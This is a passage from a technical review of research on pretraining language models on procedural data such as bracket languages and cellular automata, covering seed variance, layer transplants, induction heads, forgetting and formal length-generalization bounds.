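The bracket models were ahead at all 14 checkpoints, but each row again compares only one pair of runs. The gain may be smaller at 7 billion weights because the model is larger, or because it was trained on less text relative to its size (11 tokens per weight, compared with 33 for the smaller models). The 7-billion-weight model's gain was largest at its last checkpoint.

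The claim that brackets save at least 21 billion tokens comes from the Marin run, where the bracket model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens and the baseline scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The gap of 0.3 points is small for single checkpoints, but the bracket model was also ahead one checkpoint earlier, with 61.3 after 42 billion tokens against the baseline's 60.8 after 63 billion. Subtracting the billion tokens of brackets reduces the saving to about 20 billion. On C4, however, the bracket model never matched a baseline that was 21 billion tokens ahead, and the 7-billion-weight model did not match its baseline's next checkpoint either. The saving was therefore found for only one model size on one mixture.

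### Seeds and tokenizers

Riazhskykh and colleagues returned to the small scale used by Hu and colleagues, whose 33% saving in tokens came from a single run. They tested every combination of six European languages, three model sizes, two tokenizers, four bracket languages and three seeds, for a total of 432 comparisons with a baseline. They trained each model on 655 million tokens of text, and counted the bracket tokens as well as the text when measuring the saving.

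Savings and losses of more than 25% both occurred, and which one occurred often depended only on the random seed. For one model trained on Czech after 64-Dyck, the three seeds gave savings of 1% and 19% and a loss of 11%. Measuring progress in tokens instead of language-modeling loss makes these differences larger.

Some of the variation may come from the baseline. For the largest models trained on English with the Gemma tokenizer, all four bracket languages saved between 16% and 18% in the first run but lost between 17% and 22% in the second. Four different languages are unlikely to turn from helpful to harmful together, so it is more plausible that their shared baseline did badly in the first run and well in the second. If so, repeating only the bracket runs would not reveal the problem.

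Riazhskykh and colleagues report whether the smallest models' results agreed across the three seeds. The table counts the 24 combinations of natural language and bracket language for each tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Saving with every seed | Mixed | Loss with every seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If savings and losses were equally likely and each result were independent, one combination in eight, or about three, would show a saving with every seed, and about three would show a loss with every seed. Far more combinations show consistent savings with the Llama tokenizer, even allowing for the shared baselines, but with Gemma consistent losses are as common as consistent savings. Each bracket in the experiments is a number, and the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so bracket 209 becomes three tokens. A sequence of fixed length then contains fewer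 brackets, and the model has to combine the digits of each bracket before it can match it to another, which may be why the benefit disappeared.

English did best, saving tokens with every seed in seven of its eight combinations. The 128-Dyck setting with the Llama tokenizer saved tokens with every seed in all six languages. The effect Hu and colleagues reported therefore exists, but one run is not enough to measure it.

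### Lower loss without better scores

Besides cellular automata, Veitsman and colleagues tried four kinds of data for the first phase of training their small English, Dutch and Chinese models: piano music, protein sequences, random numbers, and sentences of meaningless symbols generated by a grammar. Like the music, the grammar is not purely procedural, because its rules and their probabilities came from parsed newspaper articles.

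All of these sources gave a loss at or below the baseline's. Music, the grammar and automata with 16 states worked best, and the best models reached the baseline's final loss with only about 60% as many tokens. Even random numbers helped slightly, although a model can learn nothing from them beyond their range. Veitsman and colleagues point out that this suggests a very simple change to the initial weights can help. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, random integers had done harm.

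The amount of text may explain these gains. The three languages together provide a few hundred million tokens, between the budgets where Stern and colleagues still found an additive benefit and the one where it was gone. Large embeddings can't explain the gains, since the initial weights had a scale of 0.02 throughout.

The lower loss did not reliably improve results on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge in the three languages. A first phase on automata with 16 states came closest to a reliable gain. Veitsman and colleagues estimate its effect at +0.4 points without fine-tuning on the tasks (95% interval −0.2 to 1.1) and +0.7 points with it (−0.8 to 2.0). A first phase on English Wikipedia raised the same scores by 1.2 points without fine-tuning and 1.3 with it. The tests can therefore detect an improvement of about a point, at least without fine-tuning, but could easily miss one of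 half a point.

### Which disagreements remain

| Study | Metric | Initialization | Comparison | Runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues, reproduction | Perplexity | Embeddings at 1, then at 0.02 | Additive | 3 | Gain of 5.4%, then none |
| Stern and colleagues, extra compute | Loss | Best of three | Additive | 3 | Gain at 50 and 100 million tokens, none at 1 billion |
| Stern and colleagues, equal compute | Loss, benchmarks | Spectral | Compute-matched | 3 | No gain in loss, no consistent gain on benchmarks |
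| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Benchmarks | One, not varied | Additive, plus a text control | Mostly 1 | Gain, except on OLMo3 |
| Riazhskykh and colleagues | Tokens needed to reach the baseline's loss | One, not varied | Fixed text, bracket tokens counted | 3 | Depends on tokenizer and seed |
| Veitsman and colleagues | Loss, benchmarks | 0.02 throughout | Additive | 5 | Lower loss, no clear gain on benchmarks |

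Some of these conclusions only appear to conflict. Stern and colleagues' additive experiments support Veitsman and colleagues' finding that procedural data can lower the loss when text is scarce and compute is not limited. The compute-matched experiments show that another pass over the text is a better use of the compute, at least for the first few passes.

The choice of metric also matters. Stern and colleagues base their main conclusion on loss, while Yamaguchi and colleagues base theirs on benchmarks. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and a model can predict most tokens from the few words before them. If a model mainly learns from brackets how to retrieve information from further back, as Yamaguchi and colleagues believe, its scores on tasks that need this could rise with little change in average loss.

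These two distinctions don't resolve the whole conflict. The additive design gave Yamaguchi and colleagues' bracket models only a little extra compute. In the middle of the long Marin run, the 3-billion-weight baseline gained about 0.05 points per billion tokens of text, so an extra billion tokens can't account for a lead of more than a point. Stern and colleagues also measured benchmarks, using DCLM CORE, which includes six of the ten that Yamaguchi and colleagues used. After 50 billion tokens, Stern and colleagues' 881-million-weight bracket model scored no better than the baseline. Yamaguchi and colleagues' 1-billion-weight bracket models gained about two points on three of the four kinds of text, and the CORE tests should have been precise enough to detect a gain of that size.

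The baselines may explain the difference. Stern and colleagues tuned theirs more thoroughly, choosing the learning rate separately and comparing the initialization with others. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model up to 3 billion weights. Their baselines probably don't have the oversized embeddings that Stern and colleagues found in the automata experiment, because their models use the same table for the embeddings and the output scores. At a scale of 1, the initial scores of the 3-billion-weight model would typically be around 50 or −50 (√2560, for 2,560 numbers per token), which would be a very bad start. But a baseline can be weak in other ways, and any head start then looks useful. Repeating the 1-billion-weight runs with a tuned learning rate, several initializations and several seeds would settle the matter with the least compute.

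### The conflict over SET

SET, the task of copying a list without its repeats, was one of the three exercises that worked best for Jiang and colleagues. But when Yamaguchi and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on SET before text, the benchmark average fell by 7.2 points. The average fell for all four kinds of text, from a drop of 3.9 points on OLMo3 to 9.0 on C4. Brackets, automata and the clause skeletons of Mita and colleagues each raised the overall average by about a point.

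Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that SET fails because a model only has to keep a record of which symbols it has seen, whereas the other exercises require it to find a particular earlier position. But the answer in SET has to list the symbols in their original order, which such a record doesn't contain. To write the next symbol, a model has to find its place in the list and look for the next item it hasn't copied. k-Shuffle Dyck doesn't fit the explanation either, since running counts are enough to predict it.

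The two groups also used SET very differently.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 3 billion |
| Different symbols | 100 | 999 |
| Procedural tokens | 2.1 million before C4 | about 1 billion |
| Loss computed on | the answer only | apparently the whole document |

The last two rows could matter most. A document in the larger experiment contains 2,048 numbers. If the generator draws the list uniformly from 999 values, about 1,300 of them belong to the random list and about 700 to the answer. If a model has to predict all 2,048 numbers, most of its billion training tokens are noise of the kind that harmed Hu and colleagues' models.

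The gap to the baseline also varied between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points for SET, compared with about 1 point or less for brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if it is larger than this deviation. By the same rule, the damage from SET is stable on only two of the four kinds of text. Such swings seem more likely to come from a training run that broke down, or was slowly recovering, than from a model that had learned the wrong skill. Each result comes from one run. Testing whether the exercise itself is harmful would require training a 3-billion-weight model on SET as Jiang and colleagues did, with a few million tokens and the loss computed only on the answers.

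## What the trained weights carry over

A model that does better on English after training on brackets may have learned an algorithm that also works on words, or the bracket training may only have left its weights at a more suitable size. Loss on text doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have switched off parts of trained models, transplanted some layers without the others, scrambled the weights, and measured how long the procedural skills last.

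Most of these experiments distinguish two kinds of transformer layer. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and each head scores the earlier positions and takes a weighted average of information from them. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Small rescaling steps called layer norms sit between these layers.

### Pruning the attention heads

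Hu and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same attention heads for English as for brackets. They trained a model on k-Shuffle Dyck, then pruned its heads step by step, keeping the loss on brackets as low as they could, until half were left. They called the full, unpruned model back for training on web text as usual, then switched off half of its heads, keeping either the bracket heads left by the pruning, the other half, or a random half. They switched off a head by replacing its output with its average output, so that later layers still received a typical value.

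The model predicted text and judged grammar better with only the bracket heads than with a random half of its heads or with only the non-bracket half. The difference from random halves was statistically significant (p well below 0.001). The full model still performed better than the bracket heads alone, so the remaining heads also contributed.

This is good evidence that training on text does not determine the heads' functions from scratch, but weaker evidence that the reused heads explain the benefit. All three pruned versions come from a model that trained on brackets first, so the comparison can't show what the reuse adds over a baseline. Any first phase of training might give some heads a lasting advantage, whether or not they learned anything about nesting. Pruning may also have kept more heads in some layers than in others, and some layers matter more in any language model. Random halves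 with the same number of heads in each layer would be a stricter control.

Hu and colleagues also scored word forms (27% of the BLiMP items) separately from syntax and meaning. Cutting the model down to its bracket heads lowered its score on word forms much more than its score on syntax and meaning, so they conclude that the bracket heads mostly handle syntax. Yet the first phase had improved the full model on word forms as well, even though the heads that matter most for those seem to lie outside the bracket half. Hu and colleagues call this improvement a second-order effect, but they don't show how it arises.

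### Transplanting one kind of layer

Jiang and colleagues kept the trained weights of either the attention layers or the MLP layers and drew new random weights for the other kind. In their tiny two-layer models, this sometimes worked far better than keeping everything. After training on SET, the whole model scored 18.9% on the task of finding a value by its marker, barely above the 11.3% of a model with no first phase. Keeping only the trained attention layers raised the score to 88.9%, which shows that they had learned the skill and that the other trained weights interfered with it.

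For Wikipedia articles and web pages, however, transferring only the MLP layers gave a larger gain than transferring only the attention layers. On C4, a model given only the MLP layers reached the baseline's loss with 42% of the text, compared with 55% when everything was transferred. For Java code without comments, transferring only the attention layers worked best. For commented code and worked mathematics problems, which mix words with formal notation, transferring both worked best. Jiang and colleagues find the result for language puzzling, because many researchers believe that MLP layers store facts, and lists of random numbers contain none.

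Lee and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with cellular automata and got a different answer.

| Main corpus | Best carrier after list exercises (Jiang and colleagues) | Best carrier after automata (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | MLP layers | attention layers; keeping the MLP layers and layer norms does harm |
| Code with comments | both together | attention layers; the rest makes little difference |
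| Code without comments | attention layers | – |
| Mathematics | both together | – |

The two papers' results on web pages do conflict. Both test nearly the same operation, giving a model new attention weights while keeping its MLP layers, but it was the best choice in one and the worst in the other. Lee and colleagues write that their finding agrees with earlier work, but the two earlier papers they cite, both from Jiang's group, deal with algorithmic tasks and images.

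Differences in the procedural data may explain some of this. Automaton sequences draw on 10,000 different patches, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers store statistics about these patches that interfere with learning words. The list exercises use only about 100 symbols, so the MLP layers have fewer such statistics to store. The list sequences also have at most 128 tokens, while the C4 sequences run to 2,048, so attention patterns learned on the lists might not suit long documents. However, attention transferred well from the Java sequences, which had 1,024 tokens, so length can't be the whole reason.

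A transplanted layer may also help because the random weights it replaces were poorly scaled. Which layers seem to carry the benefit would then depend on which part of the default initialization was worst, and this could differ between the two groups' architectures (GPT-2 and Llama). To test whether the data or the architecture matters, researchers could train two models of the same design, one on lists and one on automata, then transplant their layers before training on the same text. Until someone does this, neither result should count as a general fact about which layers hold what a model learns from procedural data.

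### Shuffled weights, noise and sharper attention

Wu and colleagues had earlier shown that random weights with the right averages and spreads could recover three-fifths of the benefit of a procedural task. Jiang and colleagues used a stricter version of this control, shuffling the weights within each layer of their best tiny models. This kept each layer's averages and spreads exactly the same but destroyed the arrangement of the weights. Accuracy on the algorithmic tasks fell sharply. It also fell quickly when they added random noise to the weights, although this test is less clean because noise also changes the size of the weights.

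They then considered whether the first phase merely sharpens attention, so that each head concentrates on a few positions. The trained heads were sharp, and transferring only the sharpest ones worked at least as well as transferring all of them. But training models with an added penalty on diffuse attention did not produce the benefit. The benefit apparently depends on which positions the heads attend to, rather than on sharpness alone.

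Better-scaled weights cannot explain the tiny models' rise in retrieval from 11% to 98%. But Jiang and colleagues report these controls only for algorithmic tasks. On text, perplexity improves by a few percent, and a change of scale could easily produce a gain of that size.

Lee and colleagues did run such a control on text, with models of 400 million weights. One set of models started from random weights that matched what they call the first-order statistics of an automaton-trained model. Another used mimetic initialization, a method by Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter that imitates the attention patterns of trained transformers without any training. To see how it works, take two tokens with vectors x and y. An attention head gives them the score

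score(x, y) = xᵀ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · y

where W_Q and W_K are two of the head's weight matrices. Mimetic initialization chooses them so that their product is close to α₁Z₁ + β₁I, a random matrix plus a multiple of the identity matrix I. If the product were exactly I, the score would be x · y, which is high when the vectors are similar. Each token would then mostly attend to itself and to tokens like it. A second pair of matrices, which determines what the head passes on, gets a product close to α₂Z₂ − β₂I. Lee and colleagues tried several values for the four strengths and report the best.

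| Starting weights | Perplexity on OpenWebText | Share of the automata's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default random weights | 17.83 | – |
| Trained on automata | 16.32 | 100% |
| Random, with matching first-order statistics | 17.77 | 4% |
| Mimetic initialization | 17.81 | 1% |

The 4% is far below the three-fifths that Wu and colleagues reported. Their models had few examples to train on after the first phase and started from a poorly suited default initialization, which would make the scale of the weights more important. Wu and colleagues also matched the average and spread of each weight matrix, whereas "first-order statistics" might mean only the averages.

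Neither control changed the scale of the token embeddings, the setting that removed the automata's advantage in the reproduction by Stern and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because the trained layers could contain structure that no simple statistic reproduces, and that structure could still mainly help the model cope with oversized embeddings. Evidence of structure in the weights therefore does not show that the structure would help a well-initialized model.

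### Induction heads

Lee and colleagues also looked for one particular mechanism. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later comes to "Ada" again. A good guess for the next word is "Lovelace", and a transformer can make this guess with two attention heads in different layers:

1. At every position, an early head records which token came just before. The position of "Lovelace" now carries the note "preceded by Ada".
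2. At the second "Ada", a later head searches for a position with that note. It finds "Lovelace" and raises the probability of that word.

The later head is called an induction head. The trick works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so a model could in principle learn it from automata and use it on English. The trick also directly helps a model on the verbatim retrieval test.

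To find such heads, Lee and colleagues fed their models random sequences of 16 to 96 tokens, each written twice in a row. With 16 tokens, position 20 repeats position 4, so an induction head at position 20 should attend to position 5. They measured each head's attention to the correct position and subtracted its attention to that position when the second half was unrelated to the first. This rules out heads that always attend a fixed distance back. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored higher than 99% of heads in untrained networks.

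Models trained on automata had 22 times as many such heads as untrained models. The threshold was set so that 1% of untrained heads pass it, which is about 8 of the 768 heads in a model of this size. So the automaton-trained models must have had around 170 each, more than a fifth of their heads.

That is a lot of heads, but the threshold is low. Heads in an untrained network haven't been trained to react to repetition, so even a weak tendency can exceed almost all of them, and the count doesn't show how strongly the heads respond. Models also form induction heads from ordinary text, so the automata only offer an advantage if they produce these heads sooner or in a more useful form. Lee and colleagues measured the heads before any training on text, so the probe doesn't show whether they survive it. It does show that automata teach a model to use its context in a way that doesn't depend on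 the automata's own symbols.

### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues argued that pretraining on brackets gives a model a bias towards hierarchical grammar, partly because its BLiMP scores rose. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of model size and text. After pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck, verbatim retrieval improved in all 12, and 7 of the gains were stable (larger than their standard deviation across checkpoints). BLiMP scores rose in 9, but only one gain was stable. The 1-billion-weight model on OLMo3 made that gain, of 4.1 points, while its average on other benchmarks fell by half a point.

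The detailed scores also cast doubt on the earlier evidence. Hu and colleagues' largest gain on BLiMP was 6.6 points, for words like "any" and "ever". In Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, the effect of brackets on the same kind of sentence ranged from −6.4 to +10.5 points, and within a single pair of runs it typically changed by 4 to 12 points between checkpoints. Scores on syntax were much steadier and hardly changed. Longer training did not make the BLiMP results more stable. On C4, the 3-billion-weight bracket model was 3 points ahead on BLiMP after 42 billion tokens and 15.5 points behind after 100 billion, while its benchmark average was ahead both times. BLiMP is evidently a poor measure of whatever these models gained.

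Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the benefit comes from better long-range retrieval, and that procedural tasks are useful when they require a model to find a specific earlier position. The gains fit this explanation fairly well. Scores improved in all 12 combinations on both HellaSwag and ReCoRD, and in 10 of them on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. In all three benchmarks, the answer often depends on earlier text.

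A side experiment by Lee and colleagues points the same way. They trained a model only on automata and measured its loss on web text after replacing the words in each document with automaton symbols. This removed the words' meanings and left the model little to use except the pattern of repetitions. The loss on this text still fell early in training, before the losses on the two kinds of data diverged.

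The account does less well when one goes through the tasks themselves.

| Task | Must the model find a specific earlier position? | Effect on retrieval | Effect on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata | yes | better | better |
| MP-Struct Core | yes, within a clause | better | better |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | no, running counts are enough | better | better |
| Copy language ww | yes | better | no gain in loss |
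| DeclRef | yes | – | no consistent lead over brackets or automata |
| SET, small models | yes | better, through the attention layers | better |
| SET, 3 billion weights | yes | much worse | much worse |
| Random recurrent networks | hardly | – | better |

To predict the second half of a string in the copy language, a model only has to find the right earlier position. Pretraining on this language improved retrieval but not the loss on web text, so better retrieval alone is not enough to lower that loss. These models might still have done better on a benchmark like LAMBADA.

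Stern and colleagues designed the language DeclRef to train retrieval. A document might declare that the name `r` has the value `Q S T`, declare some other names, and later refer to `r` again, and the model must then recall `Q S T`. Names declared inside a bracketed section expire when the section closes. The generator draws new token frequencies for every document to stop the model from relying on memorized ones. If training retrieval were what helped, DeclRef should beat the bracket language, but which of the two did better varied by setting. With plentiful text and the smallest compute budget, DeclRef raised the DCLM CORE score from 8.8% to as much as 10.8%. However, using 1% of the compute on C4 text first gave 10.6%, so the gain may have little to do with retrieval.

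Guo and colleagues pretrained models on sequences generated by random recurrent networks. A token's influence in these sequences falls below 1% within 50 tokens, so they give a model little practice in looking far back. They still helped more than k-Shuffle Dyck did, which is a problem for the view that such practice explains the benefit of pretraining.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' negative example, SET, is no better support. Training on SET can teach a model to find an earlier position, since the attention layers of a tiny SET model gave 88.9% on a pure retrieval task. The SET models with 3 billion weights did worse on everything, including BLiMP, and such a general decline is little evidence of which skill the other models had gained.

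The size of the retrieval improvement was also only weakly related to the size of the benchmark gain, whereas the two should rise together if better retrieval caused the gains. Across the 12 combinations, their correlation is only about 0.2. For BLiMP it is about −0.3, and with 12 points neither figure differs reliably from zero. The largest improvement in retrieval in these runs came from a control, a first phase of ordinary text before OLMo3, which raised the benchmark average by only about 0.3 points. At 4 of the 14 checkpoints in the long runs, the bracket model was ahead on the benchmarks but slightly behind on retrieval. Some of this mismatch may be due to the retrieval measure, which averages over the whole story and so mixes retrieval with ordinary prediction.

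ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, is another exception. Its questions don't refer to a passage, yet on Marin the scores rose by about 2.5 points at all three sizes, about as much as on LAMBADA. The model sees five worked examples first, so its use of context could still contribute. A slight improvement at everything would produce similar results.

Pre-pretraining thus improves retrieval more reliably than it improves grammar, but nobody has shown that better retrieval causes the other gains. One could test this with two of the methods above, by identifying the heads that retrieve, switching them off in both the bracket model and the baseline, and checking whether the difference on the benchmarks disappears.

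### Forgetting and interleaving

Anything useful a model learns in the first phase has to survive a much longer period of training on other data. It may not, because even switching from English to German text makes a model worse at English, and bracket sequences differ from English far more than German does.

The usual procedure discards the bracket embeddings when text training begins, so the model can no longer process brackets or be tested on them. Stern and colleagues therefore gave their models a single vocabulary that included words, brackets and automaton patches. They trained on brackets, automata or computer code for the first 5% of the compute and on web text for the rest, and kept measuring the loss on the first kind of data. In all three cases, that loss began to rise as soon as the text phase started.

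In a second set of runs, Stern and colleagues spread the same data evenly through training, so that it made up 5% of every batch. This clearly prevented forgetting, and the models kept improving at brackets, automata or code throughout. Their loss on web text was lower than when the data came first, but the difference was not significant for every kind of data, and the researchers had not tuned these runs. The value of interleaving for language is therefore uncertain.

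Stern and colleagues take the forgetting as a sign that the inductive bias disappears along with the skill. They acknowledge that the loss on brackets would rise even if the model kept everything it had learned about structure, because it has no reason to give brackets any probability once they no longer occur in training. But the loss on code also rose, and missing tokens alone would not explain that. Most of the tokens in code, such as the words in comments and variable names, also occur in ordinary text, so the model goes on predicting them. They therefore conclude that training on text gradually overwrites what the model learned.

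This shows that the models lose more than the habit of predicting certain symbols, but what they lose may be knowledge specific to code. In prose, a closing parenthesis seldom comes before a curly bracket, and a model that trains on prose will adjust to that. An inductive bias, by contrast, matters while a model is still learning. It can affect the first few thousand steps on text and so change the final weights, even if the original skill is gone by the end. A head that learned to match brackets might now match names. Because the layers around it would have changed and no longer fit the old bracket embeddings, the loss on brackets would be high even though the matching mechanism remained.

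Several results support this reply. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the bracket heads were still more important than random heads after 10,000 steps of training on text. Lee and colleagues found that automaton-trained models attended to nearby tokens in the early layers and distant ones in the later layers, and continued to do so throughout training on text. Models without the first phase showed the opposite pattern. This lasting difference is not necessarily an improvement, but it does show that training on text had not erased all the effects of the automaton training. Stern and colleagues also accept that procedural data gave the models a useful bias in their additive runs with little text. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens, which could mean that the bias had faded or that the baseline had learned the same thing from text.

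Stern and colleagues recommend that future studies track performance on the procedural data to judge whether the bias survives. Their interleaving runs are a reason for caution, because those models kept the skill completely but had only a small and uncertain gain on language. The skill and the benefit therefore do not seem to be closely tied. A more direct test would be to freeze a model's layers after text training and train only new embeddings on brackets. If it learned brackets faster than a baseline that had never seen them, the layers would still contain something from the first phase, regardless of the model's loss on the old symbols.

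## What can be measured and proved when the generator is known

The experiments on trained weights were hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what a perfect model of English would compute. For procedural data, the generator's rules determine the best possible prediction at every position. Researchers can therefore measure how far a model falls short of it, test the model on as much fresh data as they like and, in very small cases, prove how accurate it is. Most of these methods require a known source only for the test data, so they also work on models trained on web text.

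### An exact floor for the loss

Suppose a k-Dyck generator has 64 bracket types and, like the generator of Hu and colleagues, opens or closes a bracket with equal probability unless none or the maximum of 16 are open. A new bracket can have any of the 64 types, but only one closing bracket is legal. Even a perfect predictor pays 1 bit because it can't know whether the next symbol opens or closes, and in half of the cases another 6 bits because it can't know the type (log₂ 64 = 6):

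floor = 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 bits per token

This corresponds to a perplexity of 16. The floor changes when no brackets are open or when 16 are open. The floor is higher for k-Shuffle Dyck, where the generator randomly picks which of the open types to close.

| Brackets open | Floor for k-Dyck | Floor for k-Shuffle Dyck with four types open |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 bits | – |
| some, but fewer than 16 | 4 bits | 5 bits |
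| 16 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In a long string, about one position in 32 has no open brackets and about one in 32 has 16, so the average floor for k-Dyck is 3.94 bits.

No model can have a lower average loss than this, and any excess is the model's error. The size of the excess is a clue to what the model has not learned. For example, a model that tracks depth correctly but not bracket types would spread the probability of closing over 64 symbols, and its loss at ordinary depths would be 7 bits. A model that splits that probability evenly between the correct type and one other would have a loss of 4.5 bits. But if it does this at only one position in a thousand, its average loss rises by 0.0005 bits, too little to notice. Testers can find such errors by computing the excess separately for each depth, or for each distance between a bracket and its partner, because they know the generator's state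 at every position.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 small transformers on a random process with three hidden states. It subtracted the ideal predictor's exact loss from each model's loss on the same test sequences, so that unusually easy or hard sequences affected both losses equally. The remaining excess loss kept falling throughout 10 million training steps, roughly as a power law. An ordinary loss curve would have looked flat long before the end, because by then the ideal predictor's loss makes up almost all of the total.

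The lowest possible loss on web text is unknown, which makes small gains hard to judge. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, pretraining on logic lowered the final loss by about 0.01 nats. That is 1% of the avoidable loss if the baseline was 1 nat above the lowest possible loss, but 20% if it was 0.05 nats above. Researchers can estimate the lowest possible loss by extrapolating loss curves, but the estimate depends on the formula they fit.

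### Error rates from fresh samples

A generator also provides unlimited test data at almost no cost. Suppose a tester defines a failure as any string in which the model gives an illegal closing bracket a probability above 1%. If the model fails on a share p of strings, the chance that n independent strings contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

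p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 strings without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3 million strings, which is feasible for a small model. These bounds hold only if the tester chooses the model before drawing the strings. Someone who tests a hundred models and keeps one with a perfect score can't claim the same confidence.

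The bound applies only to strings from that generator, in the proportions it produces them. For example, a string begins with 16 opening brackets in a row only if 15 successive coin tosses come out the same way, which happens once in 32,768 strings. A model that failed on every such string would still pass a test of 3,000 strings 91% of the time. Since the tester controls the program, they can easily force the first 16 brackets to open, draw 3,000 such strings, and bound the failure rate on them separately.

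The same arithmetic works for held-out web pages, but their supply is limited, near-copies of them may be in the training set, and next year's pages will come from a different distribution. Failure is also much harder to define, because English has no list of legal next words. A generator avoids these problems, but only for a narrow and artificial set of inputs.

### Success on longer strings

Testing a model on sampled strings doesn't show how it handles strings longer than the generator produces. The model may have learned the rule behind its data and be able to apply it at any length, or it may have learned a shortcut that works only at the lengths it has seen. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about when a model learns the rule. Hu and colleagues based their expressivity hypothesis on an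 idea from that paper, that languages definable in C-RASP are robustly learnable.

The theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner picks from the transformers that can read n symbols and that reproduce the target exactly on every input of up to n/2 symbols. It picks one that is nearly the simplest, by a measure that penalizes layers, heads, numerical precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program defines the target, then from some length n onwards the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs of between n/2 and n symbols. In their version of C-RASP, programs can also use nearby positions and periodic ones, such as every second symbol.

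The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only finitely many different algorithms possible. Each wrong one gives a wrong output at some length, so once the training strings are long enough, only algorithms that are right at every length remain.

Real training uses only a sample of strings, and gradient descent may not find the simplest solution. Ordinary training also doesn't include the penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard random weights have a similar effect on attention between distant positions. They also assume that the model runs the same algorithm wherever the task appears in its input.

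The theory has nevertheless predicted experiments well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized to the longer strings only in the 13 languages that have programs. Strings of 51 to 100 symbols aren't a clean test because the researchers used them to choose the training settings.

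One of the four failures is a simple memory task on strings of the letters a, b and e, where a string is valid if its last letter other than e is b. The letters a and b each write to a one-bit memory, and e leaves it unchanged. A two-state finite automaton can check this, and recurrent networks learn it easily. The task is a simple model of the flip-flop task, on which Liu and colleagues had found that transformers keep making sporadic errors. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes those errors to the same limit of C-RASP. The totals of a's and b's don't show which came last, so a program that works by counting can't recover the answer. A model can therefore be unreliable even when the generator of its data is short and fully known.

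Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, have since found an algorithm that decides for any regular language whether C-RASP can define it. The answer is not always obvious. The language of strings built from the blocks `ab` and `bbaa` looks almost the same as the one built from `ab` and `aabb`, but transformers trained on the two languages had very different results on longer strings.

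The reason lies in the running difference, the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In the first language, the difference drops below zero only inside a `bbaa` block, where it must reach −2 exactly once before returning to zero. A program can count how often the difference falls to −1 and how often it falls to −2, and check that the two totals agree at the end of each block. In the second language, both kinds of block start by raising the difference to 1, and only one kind goes on to 2. An earlier `ab` block can therefore offset an illegal second rise to 2 in the totals, and the same check would miss it. The theory predicts success on the first language and failure on the second, a difference that isn't obvious from the generators.

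### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees success "from some length onwards" but doesn't give the length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that a model might therefore appear to fail only because its training strings were too short. They sought instead a bound computable from the complexity of the target. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived bounds for some small transformers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*.

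No such bound exists in general. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved this for C-RASP programs with just two levels of counting, by linking the question to a famous unsolvable problem:

1. Suppose one could compute a length N such that any two different programs of a given size disagree on some string of at most N symbols.
2. One could then decide whether two programs define the same language by trying every string up to that length. In particular, one could decide whether a program accepts any string at all.
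3. For any equation in whole numbers, such as x · y = z, there is a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its numbers of x's, y's and z's solve the equation. The same works for whole systems of equations.
4. Deciding whether the program accepts anything would therefore decide whether the equations have a solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in the 20th century that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

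In the worst case, the required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of the program's size, even for a learner that sees every string up to a given length and fits them all perfectly.

The guarantees are better for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as all real ones do. For these, Yang and colleagues proved that training strings of exponential length are enough, and that some targets need them. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* lowers the upper limit on the number of strings needed from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program, and uses this to explain an apparent exception to the theory. C-RASP can't check whether a string contains an even number of a's in general, but it can if the string contains at most 50. Transformers fail on longer strings in both cases. For the limited task, the number of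 strings that guarantees success grows exponentially with the limit. When the task is to check whether a string contains more than 50 a's, the number grows only polynomially with the threshold, and transformers generalize much better. Because these are upper limits on what a learner needs, they help explain the failure but don't prove that it was unavoidable.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combine the number of strings and their length in one formula. Their learner draws random weights until it finds a network that fits all the training data. If the N training strings are random and have up to K symbols, then with high probability its error rate on random strings of any greater length is at most

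ρ · B / (N · a(K))

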